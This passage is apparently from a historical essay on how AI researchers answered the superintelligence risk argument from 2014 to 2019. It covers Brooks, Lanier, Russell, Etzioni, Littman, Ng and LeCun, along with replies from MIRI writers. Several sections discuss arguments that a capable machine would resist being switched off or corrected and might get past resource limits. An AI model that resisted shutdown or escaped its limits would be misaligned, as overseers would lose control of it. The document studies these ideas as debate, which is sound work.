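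Bensinger also ignored Davis's criticism of another of Bostrom's proposals, to suggest to a superintelligence that it might be living in a simulation whose makers would punish bad behaviour. Davis called this belief in a God who punishes sin, rephrased for twenty-first-century philosophers, and argued that there were no better grounds than before for thinking that such a being rewards virtue.

### Davis in 2019

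Davis's opinions had changed little by August 2019, when AI Impacts interviewed him for *Conversation with Ernie Davis*. He gave autonomous AI a less than 1 per cent chance of being one of humanity's major problems within 200 years. He thought misuse by people was far more likely to cause serious harm.

The interviewer, Robert Long, mentioned a reply to the review whose author claimed that a modern person could gain great power among the Romans through knowledge alone. "I missed that, or I forgot that or something," Davis said. Long was loosely recalling Bensinger's thought experiment, in which a traveller goes back a thousand years with all the modern technology they want. In Davis's version, a genius from 2019 arrives in a Neolithic village, and the villagers can kill him however much he knows. The travellers differ in their equipment. Which one a superintelligence would resemble depends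 on how easily it could turn knowledge into tools and weapons before anyone stopped it, and neither man had addressed this in much detail.

Davis now allowed two exceptions to his argument about the off switch. Turning a machine off might be very disruptive, for example if it ran the power grid, and malicious people might build one that nobody could turn off. The first exception resembles the forum writer's point about dependence. Davis also said that a machine with common sense would realise there was no point in turning the world into paperclips. This again assumes that a machine that understands what people find pointless will agree with them.

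Davis said he would be surprised if AI matched people in all areas within 50 years, but that startling progress towards machines that understand would change his mind. Such progress would bring his dates forward, and he wrote that it "makes the problem harder". He said he would be impressed by a program that could read simple stories and answer questions about them, which language models have been doing for several years. He also said he would reconsider if some kinds of AI turned out to have an inherent tendency to pursue their own purposes, but he thought this "wildly unlikely".

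### Dietterich and Horvitz in 2015

Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz had both served on the 2008–2009 AAAI panel. In January 2015, when Dietterich was AAAI's president, they published *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, addressed to fellow computer scientists, on a research blog during AAAI's meeting in Texas. A longer statement, *Rise of Concerns about AI*, appeared that October in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists in all fields. It cited Bostrom's book and described the people who feared for humanity's survival as prominent but "mostly from outside of computer science".

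Dietterich and Horvitz doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen, because it ran counter to what computer scientists knew about the limits that computational complexity places on learning and reasoning. They did allow that self-improvement might bring "significant jumps" in ability. Complexity theory studies how fast the work of solving a problem grows as the problem gets larger, and for many problems every known method soon becomes impractically slow. Dietterich and Horvitz gave a reason for their doubt, which the 2009 panel had not done in print, but they cited no particular result. Muehlhauser and Salamon's answer to McDermott, that a machine need not solve the hardest cases of every problem to far surpass people, applies to them too. Dietterich and Horvitz also wrote that nobody had done formal work to explore the possibility of an intelligence explosion deeply. McDermott had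 started such work in 2012, also using complexity theory, but then accepted that his theorem did not rule out an explosion.

They were more concerned about machines with dangerous resources. An autonomous system in charge of weapons, financial markets or equipment for synthesising biological molecules could do great harm without being particularly intelligent. They asked researchers to concentrate on five nearer risks:

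- **Bugs.** Errors in AI software could kill people, and testing is harder when a system has learned its behaviour or meets a situation that nobody foresaw. One remedy would be a second process that watches the system and steps in when it departs from its designers' intentions.
- **Cyberattacks.** Criminals could corrupt the data from which a system learns, or the preferences it acts on.
- **The Sorcerer's Apprentice.** A system could carry out an instruction too literally. A self-driving car told to reach the airport as quickly as possible might drive at 125 miles an hour.
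- **Shared control.** People who suddenly take over from a machine may not understand what is happening, as in some airline accidents involving autopilots.
- **Economic effects.** Automation may be partly responsible for the widening gap between output per person and typical wages.

Dietterich and Horvitz came closest to the risk thinkers on the third risk. They wrote that many frightening stories about superintelligence were variations on it, and they treated it as a real engineering problem. They argued that a machine must work out what people intend and know when to stop and "ask for directions". Bostrom would have agreed with this aim, but he and Omohundro had argued that a sufficiently capable machine that already had the wrong goal would have reason to avoid correction. Dietterich and Horvitz required machines to stay "open for feedback" but did not consider this possibility.

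Several of these subjects go back to the AAAI panel. In their 2009 interim report, Horvitz and Selman had already called for work on verifying software, on malicious uses and on smooth transitions between automatic and human control, but they did not discuss machines that obey instructions too literally. Opinion on an intelligence explosion had changed little since the panel, which had also doubted it.

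The advice to the profession changed far more. The panel had wanted to reassure the public, but six years later Dietterich and Horvitz wrote that computer scientists must keep investigating loss of control even if they judged the risk "very small and far in the future". They called for deeper study of whether superintelligence, or anything else, could cause even a temporary loss of control, and for new safety practices if the danger proved significant. They wanted computer scientists to lead this work, and to listen to the public as well as inform it.

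## Essays by AI researchers in 2014 and 2015

Ernest Davis wrote his review for specialists, but in late 2014 and early 2015 other AI researchers answered the risk argument in short essays for the public, which by then had heard of it. In 2014, Stuart Russell and three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, published "Transcending complacency on superintelligent machines". They thought an intelligence explosion was already worth investigating, although economic disruption and autonomous weapons were nearer problems. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out the same year, and Elon Musk cited it in his own warnings. Rob Bensinger complained in MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* that most people probably remembered only "Stephen Hawking thinks AI is scary!" Several of the researchers' essays were replies to Hawking and Musk, neither of whom worked in AI,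 and this affected which claims the researchers chose to rebut.

### Brooks on malevolent machines

In November 2014, Rodney Brooks wrote an essay for the website of his company Rethink Robotics, advising anyone who feared machines more intelligent than people to "relax". He had told the Singularity Summit in 2007 that such machines would come. The essay, which Robohub also published as *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), was a response to unnamed "high profile people who are in tech but not AI".

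Brooks distinguished recognising things from wanting things. Deep learning, which trains networks with many layers of simulated neurons, had taught machines to tell whether a picture showed a cat. But such a machine did not know what a cat was, or that cats are more like dogs than salamanders. It could not explain its answer or work out what would follow if the answer were false, and it had no goals. Brooks thought a malevolent machine would need goals and all these abilities, as well as an understanding of what people want.

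His main example was the Roomba, iRobot's vacuum cleaner, which he thought might have more volition than any other robot in the world. It found its way around rearranged furniture, and when it detected the sound of dirt in its suction system, it circled until the noise died down. But it did not know that people or houses existed.

Brooks wrote that nobody was really trying to connect a Roomba to a program with broad knowledge, such as IBM's Watson, because the difficulties were enormous and the benefits unknown. He also did not expect faster computers to close the gap. People had flown winged aircraft for more than a century before researchers at MIT got one to land on a branch, as birds do. Faster computers helped, but the researchers also had to work out the mathematics of stalling.

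Brooks concluded that a malevolent machine could succeed only if it understood the world directly, had hands or tools that could outdo people's, and knew people well enough to outwit them. He expected this to take thousands of scientists and engineers and, most likely, centuries. He thought that with spectacular luck, AI might have "the intentionality of a lizard" within 30 years.

Brooks also cited Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's study of 95 forecasts of human-level AI. They had found that experts' forecasts did not differ from non-experts', and that forecasters had a strong tendency to put its arrival 15 to 25 years ahead. Brooks took this to mean that forecasters just guess. He described both men as MIRI researchers, although Armstrong worked at FHI, and called their report "more sober" than MIRI's worries about evil AI. He had therefore read some of the risk thinkers' research, but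 he used their work on dates, not on why AI might be dangerous.

Brooks knew the robots of 2014 as well as anyone, and Bensinger did not dispute his description of them. Brooks's forecast looks much weaker now that language models can explain an answer and reason about what would follow if a fact were false, two of the abilities on his list.

### Bensinger's reply to Brooks

In January 2015, Bensinger replied to both Brooks and the philosopher John Searle, who had reviewed Bostrom's book. Bensinger thought that Brooks had done "an excellent job" of dispelling myths about current AI, but that both men had mistaken Bostrom's argument for the nearest "evil robot panic".

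Bensinger agreed that faster hardware would not produce human-level AI by itself. But this was an objection to Kurzweil rather than to Bostrom, who was less confident of an early date than the researchers he had surveyed. Their answers implied a 10 per cent chance that human-level AI would still not exist in the 2070s, and Bostrom thought 10 per cent was too low even for 2100. Bensinger added that if AI were 200 years away and safe AI 250 years away, people would still need a head start on safety.

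Sotala had already commented on Brooks's blog. He found it "slightly curious" that Brooks wrote that nobody knew when AI would arrive, then wrote in the next paragraph that it was too far off to worry about. Sotala thought his own study supported doubt both about claims that AI was near and about claims that it was far off. Bensinger compared the situation to 1850, when people knew of many failed flying machines. They could reasonably doubt that anyone would fly within 60 years, but had no good reason to be confident that it would take centuries.

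Brooks could have answered that he based his forecast on robotics, not on the record of past forecasts. Decades of trying to make robots understand their surroundings are some evidence that the problem is hard. But they are poor evidence of whether solving it will take 50 years or 300, and Brooks's advice to relax depended on that difference.

Brooks had also assumed that a machine must be evil to be dangerous. Bensinger countered that defective software with no malice had cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 2012 by making millions of trades in 45 minutes. He then imagined a more general version of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, which would arrange objects in the world as Deep Blue arranged pieces on a board. Someone trapped on a giant chessboard with a robotic knight would want to know what moves the machine was likely to make,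 and would hardly care whether it was conscious.

This answers the point about malice. But Knight Capital's losses ended within an hour, so the case does not show that people could not stop a more capable system. Bensinger acknowledged that Bostrom's argument depends on a faulty goal not also crippling the machine, an assumption Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei had questioned in 2013. Bensinger did not discuss Brooks's claim that the machine would need tools and an understanding of people. Even an indifferent machine would need both if people tried to stop it. Brooks therefore had a good reason to think a dangerous machine would be hard to build, but not to think it would be harmless once built.

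Bensinger tried to explain why AI risk thinkers and mainstream AI researchers misunderstood each other. He wrote that the first group was discussing nuclear proliferation and humanity's "cosmic endowment", while the second was discussing "revolutionizing housecleaning" and smartphone apps. Brooks, whose company made the Roomba, could reasonably have found this dismissive of his work.

LessWrong readers were kinder to Brooks. In *Rodney Brooks talks about Evil AI and mentions MIRI*, one reader agreed with most of what he had written and thought safety research was "probably mostly premature". Another also expected AI in the distant future but saw no reason to relax, because safety research was more likely to succeed if it started early. A third said Brooks was right about intentionally evil AI but had not directly addressed machines that simply don't care about people.

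### Lanier and "The Myth of AI"

Edge published its conversation three days after Brooks's essay appeared on Robohub. It began with a talk by Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who had been chief scientist of a company that Google bought for its face recognition work. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) named Hawking and Musk as the sources of the latest anxiety. Edge's editor, John Brockman, mentioned Bostrom's book in his introduction and invited comments of up to 500 words.

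Lanier admired the techniques of AI but thought a myth had grown up around them. In his view, people who rejected traditional religion had invented a new version of it, with an end of days and an all-powerful being that they should regard with "terrified awe". Eric Horvitz had compared such ideas with the Rapture in 2009. Both men may have been right about why the story attracts people, but its resemblance to religion doesn't make it false.

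Lanier's argument about the harm the myth did was more original. Translation programs, for example, depended on phrases taken every day from the work of millions of human translators. Companies presented these programs as intelligent machines and paid the translators nothing for their examples, while the translators' earnings fell. He compared the companies' owners to priests who made people build pyramids for a god when it was the priests who benefited. This argument about who profits from AI does not depend on how dangerous later machines might be, so it is compatible with Bostrom's view of superintelligence.

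Lanier disputed the risk itself with a thought experiment in which somebody could cheaply print small drones that kill people. He said the victims would be just as dead whether teenagers, terrorists or an AI program sent the drones out. In his view, the problem was the actuator, the part of a machine that acts on the physical world. He thought society had to prevent people from doing harm with such devices, and that talk of autonomous programs was "a massive misdirection" from that political task.

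Luke Muehlhauser replied in a footnote that Lanier's argument was like thinking people rule the planet because of their actuators rather than their intelligence. Chimpanzees also have hands, but they have not made drones. Lanier had assumed that the drones already existed, so intelligence was needed only to choose targets. A more capable machine might design the drones, or find a way to do harm that nobody had thought to restrict. Restricting dangerous equipment would still make its task harder, and would help against terrorists whatever happened in AI.

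### Muehlhauser's three misreadings

Eighteen people took part in the discussion that followed Lanier's talk. Only Brooks and Russell were established AI researchers. The others included physicists, a geneticist, an economist and several writers.

Muehlhauser replied for MIRI within days. He listed three misreadings, in remarks by the physicist Lee Smolin about Moore's law, by the psychologist Steven Pinker about robots deposing their masters, and by the technology writer Kevin Kelly. He suggested that some participants "probably haven't had time to read" Bostrom's book, but allowed that they might have been answering arguments they had heard elsewhere.

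Kelly doubted that an AI would rewrite itself so that nobody else could alter it, because he couldn't see how this would help the AI. Muehlhauser answered with Bostrom's point that a machine is less likely to achieve its goal if people can change it. He noted an exception for a machine that trusted someone to change it better than it could change itself, but he did not expect a superhuman machine to trust people that much.

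None of the three worked in AI, so their mistakes are not evidence that AI researchers had ignored Bostrom. Brooks was the only sceptic among the commentators who had built intelligent machines for a living. Muehlhauser did not address him, but Bensinger replied to him some weeks later. Muehlhauser ended with the paragraph he most agreed with, by Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI. She agreed with Bostrom that the perils were as real as the benefits, and she was pleased that AAAI had spent five years holding panels on the ethics of AI.

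### Russell's answer

Russell joined the conversation after Muehlhauser had replied, with a comment titled "Of Myths and Moonshine". In it he recalled that on 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford warned that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilard thought of a chain reaction driven by neutrons. Russell concluded that the gap between an expert's denial and the discovery that refutes it may last hours rather than the centuries Brooks had suggested.

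Szilard had only an idea in 1933. He did not demonstrate neutron-induced fission in uranium until March 1939, so even in this case the experiment came more than five years after the idea. Russell had also chosen a famous example of pessimistic experts being wrong, and experts have often been right to call something impossible. He granted that the story did not prove AI would be a catastrophe, but he thought people needed only "a convincing argument" that the chance was more than infinitesimal.

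Like Muehlhauser, Russell thought many of the contributors had answered weak arguments, such as those based on Moore's law or on machines suddenly becoming conscious and evil, and had ignored better ones from Omohundro and Bostrom. His own concern was that machines would become very good at making decisions. People would give a machine a utility function that did not quite match human values, and any sufficiently capable machine would try to survive and gain resources to carry out its task.

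He explained the first problem mathematically. If a system chooses values for *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extremes, and people may care about one of those variables.

For example, a machine might run a factory beside a river and have 100 units of effort to divide between producing goods and keeping the river clean. Its objective counts only goods, so its best plan is to spend all 100 units on production. The river suffers a little if the machine can reassign only five units, but becomes filthy if it can reassign all of them. Keeping the river clean takes effort that could go to production, so a machine that is better at its job does more damage.

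Russell wanted AI researchers to change their goal from building intelligence to building intelligence "provably aligned with human values". He compared this with nuclear fusion, where containing the reaction is an ordinary part of the research. He argued that even fairly unintelligent machines would need to share some human values if they worked among people. He thought government regulation of basic research was neither feasible nor sensible.

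Russell made this proposal from inside the profession. Yudkowsky had asked researchers to adopt a problem that few of them recognised as theirs, whereas Russell described it as an unsolved part of work on which the field already spent billions of dollars a year. The proposal's weak point was the requirement that AI be "provably" aligned with human values. Michael Littman and Pei Wang had both told Alexander Kruel that nobody could prove an AI safe, and a proof of alignment would first need a precise statement of human values, which Russell himself called very difficult to pin down.

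In his answer to Brooks, MIRI's Bensinger quoted at length from Russell's late 2014 account of the problem. Muehlhauser, also of MIRI, added a note to his own reply saying that Russell had echoed some of his points.

### Etzioni on intelligence and autonomy

Oren Etzioni, who had served on the 2008–2009 AAAI panel, responded to Musk and Hawking in December 2014. University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014) reproduces his main points. He thought the popular fear of AI was wrong because it "equates intelligence with autonomy". He compared expecting AI to pursue its own purposes to expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations. AI programs at the time, he said, could not read a primary-school textbook or pass a science test for nine-year-olds. He feared that panic would lead people to restrict research that could save lives.

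The distinction between intelligence and autonomy is sound, and Bostrom relied on something like it when he separated intelligence from goals. But the risk thinkers were worried about more capable versions of programs that book flights or trade shares. Unlike a calculator, these programs choose what to do in pursuit of a purpose that somebody else gave them. Etzioni's other evidence concerned the software of 2014, and AI systems now pass such science tests easily.

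On 11 December, SeekingEternity asked LessWrong readers for their opinion in the post *Etzioni: AI will empower us, not exterminate us*. One replied that Etzioni's conclusion "must be motivated cognition", since no smart person could reach it without an enormous blind spot. The same reader also argued that a program that solves any problem it receives becomes an agent once someone puts it in a loop where it acts, looks at the result and acts again. If such a program were told to make the trains run on time, it might get rid of the passengers.

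Others in the thread defended Etzioni. One said that the objection kept coming up, so if the risk thinkers were right, "we're not communicating very well". This reader wanted a much more rigorous demonstration that general intelligence and autonomy could not be separated, and warned that accusing every sceptic of bias would persuade nobody. Another reader said that an autonomous AI could do enough damage by pursuing the ultimate goals people gave it, without inventing its own.

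Muehlhauser pointed out that in 1994 Etzioni had co-written what had become one of the most-read mainstream papers on long-term AI safety, although it was not about superintelligence. This complicates the charge of a blind spot, because Etzioni had thought about how to keep AI systems safe before most of the people in the thread had. Etzioni did not change his mind about the larger danger, and expressed much the same view in 2016 in Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*.

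### Littman on the limits of computation

In late January, Littman (2015) published a more technical objection in Live Science, *'Rise of the Machines' is Not a Likely Future (Op-Ed)*. He was responding to headlines about an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that many of his colleagues had signed. Newspapers had taken its phrase "our AI systems must do what we want them to do" as an admission that researchers might be building something uncontrollable. Littman thought his colleagues had signed only to support avoiding the technology's pitfalls.

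Unlike Brooks and Lanier, Littman summarised Bostrom's book, dividing its story into three parts. In the first, roughly the present, computers and software improve at an increasing pace. In the second, somebody creates programs as intelligent as people, and these improve themselves in a runaway intelligence explosion. In the third, a single superintelligence outcompetes humanity. Littman accepted the first part and called Bostrom's account of it "cogent and illuminating". He called the third a "philosophical romp". He objected mainly to the second, which he thought contradicted what computer scientists know.

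Littman began by mistakenly tracing the intelligence explosion to Moore's law. Good's argument was about machines designing better machines. But Littman's next point applies to that argument too. Somebody has to manufacture faster computers, at rising cost, and physics limits how quickly a transistor can switch. A machine could not avoid those limits through intelligence alone. It might still find better programs for the computers it already had, so hardware limits would slow an explosion without necessarily preventing one.

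Littman then turned to complexity theory, noting that many problems people associate with intelligence are NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed answer to such a problem, but no known method is guaranteed to find an answer quickly in every large case. (His example, splitting a number into its factors, is a poor one, because nobody has shown that factoring is NP-complete.) He explained that people cheat by building a "cartoonish" model of the part of the world that interests them and working out what happens in the model, which is faster but less accurate.

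Littman's explanation weakens his argument. If people get by with simplified models, a machine could use better models and more of them, and greatly outperform people without solving any NP-complete problem in full. Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon had made a similar reply to Drew McDermott in 2012. Littman also wrote that no computer could accurately simulate reality faster than reality itself. That may be true of a perfect simulation, but weather forecasters produce useful forecasts every day by running simplified models faster than the weather.

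Littman was more worried about trading programs that crash the economy, power grids that overreact to small fluctuations, and the under-representation of minorities in the field. He also rejected the idea that AI researchers were "asleep at the wheel". His remark about computers "suddenly waking up", which the press quoted in May, comes from the end of this essay. The quotation alone does not show that he had read Bostrom carefully and identified which step of the argument he rejected.

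### Edge's 2015 question

In January 2015, Edge asked its contributors, "What do you think about machines that think?" Gizmodo counted 182 answers in *Edge Asks The Intellects*. Bostrom began his answer, in *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), by complaining that many senior intellectuals did not know the recent work on superintelligence. He said they tended to reduce any complex new idea to "a familiar cliché" and to bring up science fiction.

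AI researchers' answers were more varied than that. MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, which Bensinger compiled that November, contains passages from 32 essays by computer scientists and software engineers. Four of the writers, including Russell, Omohundro and Yudkowsky, advised MIRI or worked there.

Thomas Dietterich divided an intelligence explosion into four steps. A system would have to experiment on the world, discover simplifying structures that make hard reasoning manageable, design new algorithms and computing devices, and give those devices the autonomy and resources to repeat the process. Dietterich considered only the last step dangerous. He knew of no system that had taken that step, but he could not rule out an explosion if a system produced enough offspring with enough variation.

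In 2009, some members of the AAAI panel had asked for a better definition of "intelligence explosion". Dietterich, who had served on that panel, now supplied one that showed where to intervene. He wanted engineers to limit the resources that an automated designer could pass on. He thought such limits were easy in practice, since engineers impose them whenever they test a new device. Some people had argued that a devious machine would talk its way past any limit, which he thought made "great science fiction".

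Omohundro's answer to the same question raises the main difficulty with Dietterich's limits. He repeated his argument that most systems have reason to avoid being turned off and to acquire resources. An ordinary device has no reason to escape an engineer's tests. The limits might still hold, especially if engineers imposed them before the machine became very capable. But everyone who built such machines would have to impose them, including companies that could earn more by giving their systems greater freedom.

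Peter Norvig criticised Good's argument, which he and Russell had quoted in their textbook. He thought Good "fetishizes" intelligence as a single superpower. Norvig had recently spent an hour reading and thinking about the Middle East without finding a solution, and he was fairly sure that a mind a thousand times faster (Bostrom's "speed superintelligence") would not have found one either. His example is a good reason to doubt that intelligence solves everything, but peace in the Middle East requires the consent of people who want incompatible things, and a machine pursuing its own goal would not need everyone's consent.

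In his answer, Norvig named unemployment and inequality as his most serious concern about future AI. He also advised people to be "careful with our mechanism design". He and Russell had used the term "mechanism design" in their 2009 textbook when describing Yudkowsky's plan. This makes it more likely that Norvig had quietly disagreed with Yudkowsky in the textbook rather than misread him.

In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, Brooks (2015) developed his argument from November. A program could correctly label a picture as a baby with a stuffed toy, but it would also accept a grotesque collage of a baby's body parts, and it could not tell a robot where to reach to pick the baby up. People see the performance and assume the program has the competence a person would have. Brooks thought fears of runaway AI were "not even remotely well grounded",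 and compared them to seeing a better car engine and expecting warp drives.

In Brooks's account, deep learning had improved on an old method, backpropagation, and by 2014 had done far better than researchers would have predicted five years earlier. He recalled that many of them had been sure backpropagation had no future, and that "they were wrong". He took this as a reason to doubt promises about the next breakthrough, but it is equally a reason to doubt experts who are sure that none is coming.

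Roger Schank, a pioneer of natural language understanding, argued that there was nothing to fear because computers have no needs. He wrote that a household robot would not form a union unless somebody built it to. Tomaso Poggio of MIT thought intelligence was a collection of solutions to separate problems, so a superhuman machine was unlikely to appear suddenly. He still favoured caution and suggested constant monitoring, perhaps by an independent multinational organisation.

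Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the founders of DeepMind, blamed Hollywood for the "doomsday images" in the media and wrote that "the reality is not so extreme". Legg had told Kruel in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century. He could consistently think the danger serious and the headlines exaggerated, but by 2015 he was writing with two colleagues on behalf of a company that Google owned, and the passage Bensinger selected has none of his earlier alarm.

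### Four objections and the replies

The table covers four objections that recur in these essays. Some replies answered a particular essay, while others appeared in the same collection as the essay.

| Objection | Made by | Reply | Did it meet the point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI is too far off | Brooks, Etzioni | Bensinger: nobody can date it, and making it safe may take longer than building it | Mostly. It answers the advice to relax, but not the doubt that early work would be useful |
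| A machine has no will of its own | Brooks, Etzioni, Schank | Russell: a capable machine with a badly specified goal is enough | Yes, for machines that choose actions; less so for tools that only answer questions |
| The fear distracts from present harms | Lanier, Littman | Russell: household robots and self-driving cars need human values too | Partly. Some research serves both purposes, but it would not get Lanier's translators paid |
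| People can switch it off or limit its resources | Dietterich, on resources | Omohundro: most goals give a machine reason to resist | Partly. It explains why a machine would try, but not how it would succeed |

GiveWell published an outside assessment, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, in August 2015. Its staff had asked senior computer scientists for sophisticated arguments that the risks were not worth preparing for. They considered the discussion of "The Myth of AI" broadly representative of the arguments they had found, and "largely unconvincing". They agreed with Russell that many critics had ignored the best arguments. GiveWell was not entirely neutral, since Steinhardt and Amodei were now its scientific advisers and it had followed MIRI's work for years. Its choice of a representative discussion was also questionable, because that discussion included two AI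 researchers and Davis had published a far more thorough critique elsewhere.

GiveWell was less sure than Littman about the open letter because it could not tell how many signatories really supported research on loss of control. It saw real support as a reason to take the problem seriously, but it would also worry if they had signed without much thought, since the people best placed to examine the question would not be examining it. Because this reasoning supported concern in either case, the signatures were poor evidence for that concern.

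GiveWell's own doubts were better than most of those on Edge. GiveWell thought researchers might build powerful tools long before they built agents that act on their own, and that the tools might change the world so much that the original danger no longer applied. It also thought a machine with a faulty goal might alter its own reward signal and then do nothing dangerous. Finally, it noted that chess programs took decades to get from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone, whereas Bostrom expected AI to pass quickly through the range of human ability.

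## Remarks to the press, including "overpopulation on Mars"

While Brooks, Lanier and Littman wrote essays in reply to Musk and Hawking, reporters asked other AI researchers whether the two men were right. Andrew Ng, who had served on the 2008–2009 AAAI panel, gave a memorable answer. He had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google, and by 2015 he was working for Baidu, a Chinese search company.

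### How Ng's remark became shorter

The news site Fusion published the first known version of Ng's Mars remark in an interview that survives on Splinter as *The case against killer robots*. Siegel (2015) linked to it from Robohub on 27 February 2015, so it appeared on or shortly before that date. Ng told the reporter that he did not work on "preventing AI from turning evil" for the same reason that he ignored overpopulation on Mars. He said that in a few hundred years people might live on Mars and be dying there of pollution, and someone might ask how he could not care about them, but that it was "just not productive to work on that right now".

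Ng was less dismissive later in the interview. He said that AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but that this was so far away that he didn't "know how to productively work on that".

Ng gave shorter versions in early 2016. In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, an answer on Quora, he made the same comparison and added, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" On 9 March he told a conference in San Francisco, "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." Higginbotham (2016) reported the remark for Fortune in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*.

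| Version | What Ng compared with overpopulation on Mars | What he conceded |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion, February 2015 | His own work on "preventing AI from turning evil" | AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years; he did not know how to work on it |
| Quora, early 2016 | Anyone's worry about "AI evil superintelligence" | Nobody could predict the next breakthrough |
| Fortune, March 2016 | Anyone's worry about "killer robots" | Robots might some day be intelligent enough to worry about |

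In 2015 Ng was explaining why he had chosen not to work on the problem himself, which left open whether others should. By 2016 he was describing the worry itself as misplaced, and he no longer mentioned that he did not know how to work on the problem. The change was not due to reporters, since he wrote the Quora answer himself. In it he also claimed that fear of "evil killer AI" was leading policy makers to "misallocate resources to address a phantom", but he gave no example.

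Higginbotham reported Ng's concession about the distant future outside the quotation, so anyone who repeated only the quotation left it out. Ng, who had already served on AAAI's committee on the subject, also told the conference that he did not object to such committees, "but I don't want to be on it".

### Testing the comparison

Ng's conclusion in 2015 was that he should leave dangerous AI alone for the time being. The comparison with Mars supports this if four claims are true:

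1. **Dangerous AI is centuries away.** Ng's evidence was that translation programs had read far more English and Chinese than anyone could in a lifetime, yet translated much worse than people did. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. This was a good reason to expect that researchers needed new ideas, but not that finding them would take centuries. If nobody could predict the next breakthrough, as he wrote on Quora, he could not rule out an early one. The most-cited AI authors who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey had put even odds of human-level AI at 2050, and one forecasting group now expects AI that can replace the best AI researchers in 2027.

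2. **Nobody can do useful work on it yet.** This was Ng's best point. In 2013 even Jacob Steinhardt, who accepted that the shutdown problem was real, had thought it too early to work on. Other academics disagreed, or at least wanted the money. When Musk pledged $10 million for research on AI safety, they applied for it, according to The New Yorker's profile of Bostrom.

3. **People will have time to act once they can see the danger.** This is true of overpopulation. A Martian colony of 1,000 people that doubled every 25 years would take 250 years to reach a million, and its inhabitants would notice the crowding long before then. It may not be true of an intelligence explosion, which could leave people very little time. The comparison therefore assumes a slow, visible danger, although the speed of the danger was one of the main things in dispute.

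4. **Other problems need the effort more.** Ng was more worried about machines taking people's jobs faster than earlier waves of automation had. This was a sensible priority for him, but a profession with thousands of members can work on both.

The New Yorker profile includes a cautionary example of a claim of the first kind. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT said that machines would not be able to describe an image's content without another cycle of basic research, which he expected to take at least 20 years. A month later Google announced a network that wrote captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio replied that the system did not understand what it saw, but he conceded that human intelligence might be no different, "in which case I am wrong".

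In slides for a January 2017 conference, Stuart Russell (2017) wrote that a better comparison than Ng's overpopulation on Mars was a hugely expensive project to settle people there "with no plan for what to breathe". Russell's comparison corrects a serious omission in Ng's, because in 2015 Baidu and its competitors were paying people to make machines more intelligent, while nobody was trying to overpopulate Mars. Settlers would also need air on the day they arrived, so they could not wait until the shortage became pressing.

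However, everyone knows that people cannot breathe on Mars, whereas Ng did not accept that advanced AI would be dangerous unless someone made it safe. He could also have answered that anyone designing a spacecraft to Mars plans for air as an ordinary part of the job. Russell's version is convincing only to someone who already thinks that AI companies might neglect the equivalent of air. Russell also had a reply to people who said it was too soon to worry. If astronomers expected an asteroid to hit the Earth in 2066, he asked, "when exactly do we worry?" This is a good question to put to Ng, although astronomers would know the date of the impact and nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive.

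### LessWrong readers on Ng

In March 2015 a LessWrong member called OphilaDros posted extracts from the Fusion interview under the title "Andrew Ng disses UFAI concerns" (UFAI means unfriendly AI). One reader objected that Ng had only said he did not know how to work on the problem productively, which the reader thought "seems accurate" even for someone who had looked into it. Someone replied that Ng was suggesting the concern was ridiculous by comparing it to a problem that would be absurd to work on, and feared that remarks like his would make it seem again like a "weird problem only weird people will spend time worrying about".

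Another member called the title "tribal talk". OphilaDros then changed "disses" to "dismisses", and the thread is now called *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*.

Vaniver, who had suggested the new title, complained that the interview mixed up several questions: whether a machine could be highly intelligent whatever its goal, how soon such a machine might arrive, and whether the danger was like a Hollywood film. Ng had rejected the film version and an early date. Vaniver was not sure what Ng thought about goals, and pointed out that none of this addressed Ng's objection that he saw no fruitful open problem.

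A less charitable reader wrote that AIs "don't turn evil" but depart from their intended programming, and that the danger was as close as a self-driving car hitting a crowd to avoid a dog. Someone replied that every technology has safety problems, and that fire had burned people but nobody had refused to use it until they could prove it would not become "unfriendly".

The discussion was fairer to Ng than a thread three months earlier had been to Oren Etzioni. But Ng had said he did not know what to work on, and nobody in the thread named a problem for him to try.

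### LeCun and the Singularity

Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI research, was one of the sceptics reporters quoted most, and they often asked him about Ray Kurzweil. In February 2014 an interviewer for KDnuggets, a data science website, asked whether AI would reach the "Singularity as described by Ray Kurzweil". LeCun replied that people would eventually build machines that rivalled them in intelligence, but he did not really believe in the singularity. *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun* (Piatetsky, 2014) gives his reasons.

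LeCun compared research to driving in thick fog. Each new method feels like an open highway, but it may be a parking lot with a brick wall at the far end. He also argued that progress which looks exponential may be following a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises quickly and then levels off. The mathematics supports him. On the standard curve of this kind, the growth rate at any moment is

growth rate = k × (1 − f ÷ L)

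where f is the present level, L is the ceiling and k is the rate at the very beginning. When progress has reached 5 per cent of the ceiling, it is still growing at 95 per cent of its original rate, and few measurements of AI are precise enough to show the difference.

LeCun's objection that progress will level off is strong against anyone who extends a curve into the future, as Kurzweil did. It is much weaker against the intelligence explosion, because nobody can tell from the early part of a curve how high its ceiling is. If the ceiling is far above human ability, progress will level off only after machines have far surpassed people. LeCun also said that the singularity requires an asymptote, meaning that ability would have to become infinite by a particular date, but I. J. Good's argument does not require that.

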